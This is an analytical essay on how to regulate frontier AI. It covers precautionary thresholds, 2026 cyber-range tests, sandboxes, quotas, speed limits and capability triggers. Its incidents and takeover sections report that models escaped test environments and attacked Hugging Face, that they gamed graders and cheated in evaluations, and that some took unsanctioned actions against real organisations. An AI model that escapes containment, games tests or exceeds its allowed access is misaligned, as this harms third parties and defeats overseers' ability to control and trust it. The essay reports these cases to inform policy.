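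Maximin's supporters disagree about which values justify it. Some prefer it because they dislike acting on unknown probabilities, so better evidence could remove their reason for using it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the wish to avoid risk is a better foundation, which would remain even if people knew the probabilities. It also allows for rules that give extra weight to the worst case but still count other outcomes.

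The chance of surviving 100 risks of 1% each is 37%, whatever one's values. Other questions are also factual, including whether AI will expose humanity to risks of that size, whether it would protect people from other disasters, and how a rival country would respond to a pause. Two people who agree that an AI system has a 5% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise halve the death rate may still disagree about whether to build it, and no experiment will settle that. But if they disagree about whether it would halve the death rate, medical trials can at least show how well its treatments work.

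## Whether AI meets the exception for grave harm

Even Thierer would restrict some technologies before they cause harm. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* allows the most extreme precautionary controls only where the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Thierer thinks that autonomous weapons clearly pass this test, that some police profiling algorithms may pass it, and that the vast majority of AI technologies don't. But he wrote this in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the most capable models can now do things that no AI product could then.

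### Whether one criterion is enough

The word "or" suggests that a harm needs to meet only one of the six criteria. On that reading, the exception would cover cars, kitchen knives, and a chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose, because they all directly threaten life and limb. Thierer can't mean this, because he also writes that most AI failures will be mundane and that engineers learn from them to improve their designs.

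If a harm had to meet all six criteria, almost nothing would qualify. A nuclear war would be catastrophic and irreversible, but few people think one is highly probable in any given year. Thierer's own examples would fail too. Police profiling can send an innocent person to prison, but that isn't a catastrophe on the scale of a war. He also accepts limits on civilian nuclear and chemical technologies because they can pose grave danger if people misuse them, which is a much lower standard than "highly probable".

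The list makes more sense if its criteria cover different things. "Irreversible", "catastrophic" and "life-threatening" describe how bad a harm would be, "probable" and "tangible" concern the evidence for it, and "immediate" concerns how long people have to react. A regulator could require that a harm be severe and then ask for less certainty the more severe it is, as the threshold $p > F/(F+M)$ does. This reading fits Thierer's treatment of chemicals better than either literal one. It would also allow milder precautions when the evidence is weaker, since his test applies only to the most extreme controls.

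Most everyday applications of AI fail this test. A holiday planner can't do severe harm. A tool that recommends drug doses can kill, but hospitals can stop using it. The difficult cases are frontier models, and the most detailed evidence about them concerns hacking.

### What the 2026 hacking tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

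AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy. Three OpenAI models tried it:

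| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April.

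The conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to make the model refuse such work. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

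Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about those conditions, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The runs are much weaker evidence about an attack on a company with an alert security team. The missing safeguards matter less to someone worried about theft of the model, or about a similar model with open weights, because neither a thief nor a downloader has to keep the safeguards.

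OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this threshold.

In a separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular tested the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy problems, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" problems.

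The ability to break into networks brings frontier models closer to the nuclear and chemical technologies that Thierer would limit because of possible misuse. It could threaten lives if attackers used it against hospitals or power grids. But it doesn't make a catastrophe highly probable, because a person still has to use it, or the model has to use it unasked. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That is a forecast by an agency whose job is to guard against such attacks, and it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants evidence of actual harm.

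### Incidents before release

Some harm has already happened. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real computer systems while the companies were evaluating the models' security skills. In most cases the models used basic methods.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking problems in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how the models looked for answers and for clues about the grading instead of solving the problems directly. They eventually escaped the environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Other AI experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia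 and the United States.

It is hard to say how common such incidents are. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that went wrong. The figures may be compatible, because many of the tens of thousands could be trivial, but outsiders depend largely on the companies to decide which ones matter. Government testers have had accidents too. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

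The incidents were tangible and immediate, so they would meet the exception if any one criterion were enough, but they weren't catastrophic. Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of a breach of a Medicare data portal as minor, though he also called the breach completely unacceptable, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The incidents matter more as evidence about probability, because until then a sceptic could say that models did serious damage only when a person told them to.

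A supporter of trial and error can reasonably argue that these were small mistakes from which people learned. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations, and MacCarthy and Beier think better controls might have contained OpenAI's models. But this defence requires someone to notice the mistake quickly. The Medicare breach happened in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

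The incidents also cause a problem for both defaults as people usually state them. Permissionless innovation and most precautionary rules concern whether a product may go on sale, but these models did their damage before the public could use them. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want governments to regulate development and testing. They doubt that any containment is perfect, since a sufficiently capable model might escape even the best available. A holiday planner can't do much before it has customers, so release is still the sensible time to assess its safety.

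### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

If AI makes hacking much easier, we would expect to see more of it. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 recorded software flaws for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

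VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share of flaws that attackers exploited at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", as quoted in The Next Web. Similarly, Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

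This is good evidence against the idea that damage rises in proportion to the number of flaws found. Defenders do much of the searching, and they report what they find so that the software's makers can fix it. A ban on models that find flaws would have stopped this work too.

The 1.4% is a poor measure of danger, though, because the total includes all the flaws that defenders found first. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. A 1.4% share of the 2025 total would be about 670 flaws, and the same share of the total by mid-November 2026 is about 1,400. Other counts show a smaller rise. Researchers at Cisco Talos, whose work Hinton describes, found that recorded flaws had risen by 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws by 37%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited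 flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Because exploitation often takes months, attackers may still exploit some of the AI-found flaws that nobody had exploited by June.

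Attackers don't need new flaws. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software fixes. On 3 November, the NCSC warned in its annual report of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so a count of newly exploited flaws would miss most of these attacks.

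The NCSC's account gives some support to each default. The agency says attacks are rising, partly because of cheap open models. But it also says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that the current tools are easy to detect. An organisation that fixes its old weaknesses is safer however the law treats models. Wildavsky recommended this sort of general preparation, but many organisations haven't done it.

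### How long a capability can still be withdrawn

OpenAI can still withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody can withdraw an open-weights model. A frontier capability therefore becomes irreversible once an open-weights model matches it.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The gap may be shorter on general benchmarks, where Sebastian Raschka calculated about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

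OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If AISI's estimate still holds, anyone will be able to download a model that is similarly capable at hacking between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability, so this could take longer. Developers might also remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this works for open models of proteins, but that further training might restore what developers removed.

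A lag of a few months between closed and open models leaves little time to write a law, but it gives security teams time to fix software. If a developer gives them early access to a closed model, they can repair some of the flaws it finds before an open model can find them. This is a reason for delay even if everyone knows that the capability will spread. However, because the lag is short, restrictions on the leading companies alone may not keep the capability out of attackers' hands for long.

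Irreversibility alone can't meet the exception. A small model that transcribes speech is as impossible to recall as a frontier model, but nobody needs to recall it.

### Warnings of takeover and the case for a normal technology

None of the evidence so far shows a catastrophe, but some researchers expect one soon. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

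MacCarthy and Beier quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the attack seemed to her more than halfway to a complete AI takeover.

A regulator has to look at the reasons behind these figures, because they aren't measured frequencies. OpenAI's models did search for clues about their grading, which is the behaviour Christiano describes. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. But a takeover would require much more. A model would have to obtain computers and money, keep people from switching it off, and go on doing so while companies and governments tried to stop it. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that a model can escape from a badly secured test, but much weaker evidence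 that it could carry out the later steps.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower development of useful products and the even slower changes in how people and organisations work. They expect people to be most cautious where mistakes would do the most harm. A hospital or an army, for example, would want to see a system work reliably in less important jobs before giving it any real power.

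They also argue that a model's developer often can't tell harmful uses from harmless ones. An email that asks an employee to open an attachment may be fraud or ordinary business, depending on facts that the model doesn't have. They would therefore put most defences where the harm occurs, for example in email filters and software updates. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They would rather make society more resilient than keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because restrictions on access are hard to enforce and fail badly once someone gets round them.

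The vulnerability figures and the NCSC's advice about basic security fit this view well, but the incidents are harder to reconcile with it. Slow adoption protects people from a system that can do harm only after deployment, but OpenAI's agents reached other people's computers during testing. A defender of the view could answer that this was an ordinary engineering failure with known remedies, such as better isolation and monitoring. That answer is persuasive as long as containment improves at least as fast as the models do.

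On hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for flaws tend to help defenders, who can run them before they release software. But Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Both could be right about different organisations, since Microsoft can fix a thousand flaws in a month but a small hospital may take a year to install the fixes.

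Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for most everyday applications. Even people who fear an AI takeover rarely expect one to come from something like a homework tutor. For frontier models, the argument depends on whether people keep control of what the models can access, because slow adoption won't help if they lose that control.

### What counts as proof

Thierer says that critics must prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, not just hypothesise about it. For a takeover or a large attack on infrastructure, nobody has the probabilities that such an analysis needs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for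 conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The hacking tests illustrate both sides. If a legislature had made The Last Ones its official safety test in April 2026, the test would soon have stopped distinguishing between frontier models. A legislature that relied in September on the fact that attacks had not risen would have had to revise its view by late November.

Waiting for better tests may not help either. Bengio and colleagues find that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a test would detect it 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. A clean result then reduces the chance to about 1%. If the model recognises half of the tests and does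 not display the capability in those, the test detects it only 45% of the time, and a clean result leaves a chance of almost 6%.

Unreliable tests favor whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof, because they leave the question unsettled. Some companies have already acted as though they bore part of that burden. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

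*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating systematically neglects harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. It argues that this standard also favours the companies that hold the evidence, since they can choose what to disclose. The paper compares recent calls for evidence-based AI policy to the way tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

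The comparison has the same weakness as the European Environment Agency's case studies, because we now know that the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were right. An AI company that asks for evidence may be stalling, or it may be right that the danger is small. The argument about who holds the evidence is stronger. Outsiders know about most of the 2026 incidents because the companies disclosed them, so a rule that applies only once there is public proof gives a less candid company a reason to stay quiet.

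Casper and his co-authors want the first AI rules to produce evidence rather than restrict AI without it. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, incident reports, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in the journal *Science*, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that governments encourage evaluation before release, require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models. Narayanan is a co-author, so people who see AI as a normal technology can support such rules too.

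The threshold formula shows why agreement is easier here. Suppose an incident-reporting rule would cost society \$10 million if AI is harmless, and would prevent enough harm to have a net benefit of \$10 billion if AI is dangerous. The rule is worth having if the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. A ban with the same net benefit if AI is dangerous, but a cost of \$10 billion if it is harmless, would need a chance above 50%. The case for reporting is much weaker for everyday applications. If every small company with a chatbot had to file reports, the total cost would be much higher and most of the reports would be about trivial mistakes.

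Rules that produce evidence don't settle what a company may do while that evidence is being gathered. They also can't produce direct evidence of a harm that could happen only once, such as an AI takeover. Waiting to act until experience shows that a takeover is highly probable is in effect permission, while requiring proof that it can never happen is prohibition. Researchers can still test for the steps that would lead to a takeover, such as a model escaping containment, hiding what it can do or resisting being switched off.

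## Permission in stages

A law can also allow a technology up to a limit, such as a number of users or an amount of computing, and let the limit change as evidence arrives. Drug companies already test a new medicine on a few dozen people before they give it to thousands. These rules differ mainly in what they limit and who decides when to change the limit.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product under relaxed rules. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for a sealed computer environment like the one OpenAI's models escaped from.) The idea comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose *Regulatory sandbox* proposed in 2015 a "safe space" where businesses could test new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Compliance Week's *FCA's regulatory sandbox to drive innovation and competition* reports that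 an unlicensed firm could get a restricted licence for the test alone, and a licensed firm could get an assurance that the FCA wouldn't punish it for the test later. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* says that firms test their products in the live market, with safeguards. More than 50 countries have since set up financial sandboxes.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimates that entering the British sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its chance of raising any by 50%. Firms that entered also survived longer and patented more. An earlier version (2020) found that small and young firms gained most, and that those whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from officials guiding people through unfamiliar rules. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan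 (2022) found that after one start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money.

These results cover funding and survival, not harm to customers. Investors may have taken a place in the sandbox as a sign of official approval, whether or not the product was safe. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that sandboxes make products look legitimate without addressing risks to the wider financial system.

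*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in another. Under the Act and the European Commission's draft rules, a company applies before its system goes on sale and agrees with the national authority on a plan covering goals, timetable, methods and safeguards. It then develops and tests the system under supervision for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions. If the company follows official guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test, but it must still pay for any damage it does to others. Afterwards, it can use its sandbox records to help show that it complies with the Act.

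Joining the sandbox is voluntary. A company that doesn't join can sell its system once it meets the Act's ordinary requirements, so the sandbox helps companies comply but doesn't control who may enter the market. Marcelin also warns that companies may pick the country with the least strict sandbox.

In May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had a working AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but a timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2 August 2027. The working sandbox was Spain's, which received 44 applications and closed in June 2026 after 11 systems had completed it, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Companies learned about their obligations, adapted their systems and had officials check the results. Officials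 also published guides for other companies. The sandbox helped companies with a complicated law, but it provides little evidence about whether sandboxes catch dangerous systems.

The EU is expanding the approach anyway. ACT, an industry group, welcomes a 2026 amendment that creates an EU-level sandbox and allows more real-world testing outside sandboxes (*What European startups and SMEs should know*, 2026). In September the Commission proposed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which Divissenko describes as non-binding (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). Member states agreed on a set of principles on 4 December (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

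### A hard limit when the developer learns in private

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns about a technology by scaling it up and a regulator that can't see what the developer has learned. The regulator also doesn't know how fast the developer will learn, or whether it will learn anything, so the paper looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, meaning its result under the worst possible learning process. The model assumes that nobody can undo development and that, on the same evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, for example because it doesn't pay for all the damage.

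Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, experiments without further charge up to a quota, and then has to stop. There is no further charge because a developer worried enough to stop early is doing what the more cautious regulator would want. A developer who wants to continue past the quota may have strong or weak evidence of safety. The regulator can't tell which, so it has to stop every developer at the quota.

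An invented example shows why a tax on each unit of scale can fail. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a technology is safe. If it is, the developer and society each gain 1 for every unit of scale $s$. If it is dangerous, each loses 1 per unit, and society loses a further $0.01s^2$ because the damage to other people grows faster than the technology. Society's expected payoff is

$$0.6s-0.4(s+0.01s^2)=0.2s-0.004s^2,$$

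which is highest at 25 units. The developer expects to gain 0.2 per unit at any scale, so it continues until it reaches a technical limit, say 1,000 units. A tax of 0.3 per unit would stop it. But if a few small trials pass without an accident and the chance of safety rises to 70%, the developer expects to gain 0.4 per unit. It then pays the tax and scales up to 1,000 units.

| Rule | Chance that the technology is safe | Scale the developer chooses | Society's expected payoff |
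|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1,000 | −3,800 |
| Tax of 0.3 per unit | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 0.3 per unit | 70% | 1,000 | −2,600 |
| Quota of 25 units | 60% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Quota of 25 units | 70% | 25 | 8.1 |

The payoffs exclude tax revenue, but the 300 that the tax would raise in the third row makes little difference. The quota also has a drawback when the chance of safety is 70%, because society would then do best at about 67 units, with a payoff of 13.3.

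A higher tax makes the developer wait until it is more confident that the technology is safe, but a longer period without accidents can give it that confidence. This is most likely with technologies that cause rare disasters, because nothing bad happens for a long time even if the danger is real. The developer may reason correctly from its evidence and still continue too far, because it bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a constant tax rate, the regulator's worst-case loss can grow without limit as the possible scale increases. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale prevents this, because it eventually works like a quota.

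The size of the quota depends partly on the fee. In the paper, the regulator values the revenue and charges the developer's whole expected gain. In this example, that would mean a quota of 50 units and a fee of 10. A regulator who doesn't care about revenue should keep the quota at 25.

When the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota, but only in response to its own beliefs. If a developer's word were enough to raise the quota, every developer would claim to be confident. So the regulator needs its own experts and tests, or it will have no good reason to raise the quota for a safe technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, but their quota applies to every developer of the technology, while joining an EU sandbox is voluntary.

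### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting, which were studied separately by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman. When both are combined, the rule with the best guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and changes as officials learn. Officials set the limit at the pace they would choose if they controlled the technology themselves. The developer can go slower but not faster.

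Suppose the earlier example lasts for two years that count equally. By the end of the first year, a study will change the estimated chance of safety from 60% to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. The best scale for the second year would be 150 units at 80% and zero at 40%. But development is irreversible, so whatever the developer built in the first year will keep causing expected losses if the result is bad. The first-year cap should therefore be about 7 units, compared with 25 if no study were coming. The cap then rises to 150 after a good result and stays at 7 after a bad one. If the study needed wider use to succeed, that would be a reason to set the first cap higher.

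The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it, whatever the developer has done. Many other rules are not. For example, if officials promise a developer a payment for reaching the cap, they will later do better to cancel it, because a developer with worrying private evidence would then be more willing to stop early. The developer can foresee this and won't believe the promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if scale increases in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee whatever the developer learns and however much it discounts harm to others. The proof assumes that the regulator's goals don't change, so it doesn't cover a new government with different goals.

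The model has one developer, and a regulator who can measure its scale and stop it at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them. They also think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, before the public knew about that summer's attacks by AI agents.

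### Beta tests and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a beta test, in which the regulator caps the number of users, before full release. They explain why taxes wouldn't achieve the same result. A tax equal to the damage a product has done works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too early. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects, with a correction for the developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax. A cap on users doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes, and it still works when the damage is larger than the developer could pay.

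The best size for the test is

$$n=\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$, the number of testers that is certain to produce useful information. $N$ is the population, and $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1, is lower when small tests are more informative. $\Lambda$ is the expected future benefit per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss per tester now. With a million people, $\kappa=10{,}000$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\Lambda=0.01$, the test should have 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing useful information. A developer who ignored some of the harm and thought $\Lambda$ was 0.02 would want all 10,000.

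Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the cap will be too low. The result also depends on being able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, they find that the regulator should either allow or forbid it. But they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which makes information worthless by assumption. A small trial can be worth running even if its effects are permanent, as with the exploratory oil wells.

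Companies sometimes run such tests voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos, partly to learn about the model's risks before wider deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would do this. Glasswing shows that a company can do it without a law requiring it, though Anthropic itself decided who got access and when to expand it.

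### Capability triggers

A limit can also depend on a model's abilities. A capability trigger makes certain safeguards compulsory once a test shows that a model has a specified dangerous ability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have written such triggers into their own safety frameworks.

OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. An internal group of safety staff reviews the tests and recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

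Google DeepMind adds an alert threshold below each dangerous level, so that its staff can prepare before a model reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025. The margin is useful because a company may need months to build safeguards, and a new model can gain an ability between one test and the next.

Anthropic acted on a trigger in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with filters for dangerous questions and stronger protection against theft of the parameters.

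OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be Critical in hacking but still launched it, relying on safeguards meant to make the model refuse hacking tasks. A trigger like this is therefore only as strict as the judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate, which the framework leaves to OpenAI's leaders.

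Companies can also rewrite their triggers. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that stopping while less careful competitors continued could leave the world less safe. That may be true, but the old promise mattered most when such competitors were continuing.

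The 2024 model by Koh and Sanguanmoo suggests that the companies' limits lack outside control, because they change with the companies' own beliefs, whereas the model's quota changes with the regulator's. Company triggers are still useful because they require staff to decide in advance which results would be alarming and to prepare a response. But for a trigger to be a limit that the developer can't move, an outside body must be able to check both the test and the safeguards.

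### Where to place the gate

Sandboxes and beta tests mostly control access by customers. After the incidents of summer 2026, MacCarthy and Beier consider control at that stage too late. OpenAI's researchers didn't monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face, and gave them as much time and computing power as they needed to keep trying to escape. They quote Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". MacCarthy and Beier propose that policymakers oversee the development of science-based protocols for AI research.

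Their argument exposes a problem with capability triggers. Testing whether a model can hack requires letting it try, and several of the incidents happened during such tests. A company therefore needs secure containment before it tests for the ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. A protocol could require a sealed network, live monitoring, and a person authorized to stop the test.

A gate before training can check whether the developer's security would protect the finished model from theft, but not what the model can do, because it doesn't exist yet. A gate before internal use lets testers examine the model before thousands of employees give it access to company systems. A gate before release can address how customers might misuse the model. A frontier model may need all three gates, but a holiday planner built on an existing model needs at most the last.

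### Weak tests, poor measures and limits that stay

Every staged rule gives the developer a reason to pass the next test, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A clean beta test can also be weak evidence about rare misuse, even if it is good evidence about common mistakes. If one user in 100,000 would use a model to attack a hospital, a random group of 10,000 testers has less than a 10% chance of including such a person, and a carefully vetted group has an even smaller chance.

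Scale is also hard to measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computing used in training as one measure for AI, but the same computing produces more ability as methods improve. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years. Officials could instead limit the number of users or a system's measured abilities, but a few users can do a lot of damage with a hacking tool, and ability tests need skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the EU's model evaluation unit in July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

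Competition makes voluntary limits hard to keep. MacCarthy and Beier describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies press ahead because any one that slows down alone might permanently lose. They trace this thinking to 2015, when Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if powerful AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A legal speed limit can solve this problem within one country because it slows every company there. It can also keep a foreign company from selling a model there until the model has passed the same stages, but it can't stop the company from training the model abroad or publishing its parameters.

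Finally, a temporary limit, like the European Commission's provisional measures, may become permanent if nobody does the research. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that holding up technological progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy", but their quota rises only if the regulator becomes more optimistic. With a sunset provision, the limit would instead lapse if nobody did the research, and the technology would spread without having been studied. A legislature might do better to schedule a small increase each year unless officials find evidence of danger, and to allow a large increase only after good test results. If even a small increase could cause a catastrophe, the legislature needs to fund the tests before it sets the schedule.

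## Free release with liability, disclosure and readiness to act

A government can let companies release AI models without permission and still attach duties to the release. It can make them pay for the damage their models do, or make them tell officials what their tests found. It can also prepare to intervene, and it can help likely victims protect themselves. None of this delays a release, so a supporter of permissionless innovation can accept all of it.

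### How liability makes a developer count the harm

Suppose a company is about to release a model that criminals could use for fraud. There is a 2% chance that they will do \$500 million of damage with it, and a filter costing \$4 million would cut that chance to 0.5%. If the company has to pay for the damage, it will pay an average of \$10 million without the filter and \$2.5 million with it. The filter saves more than it costs, so the company installs it, even if no regulator knows that such a filter exists.

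Liability also affects whether the company releases the model at all. The filter and the remaining damages together cost \$6.5 million on average, so the company would release a model that would earn \$20 million but drop one that would earn \$6 million.

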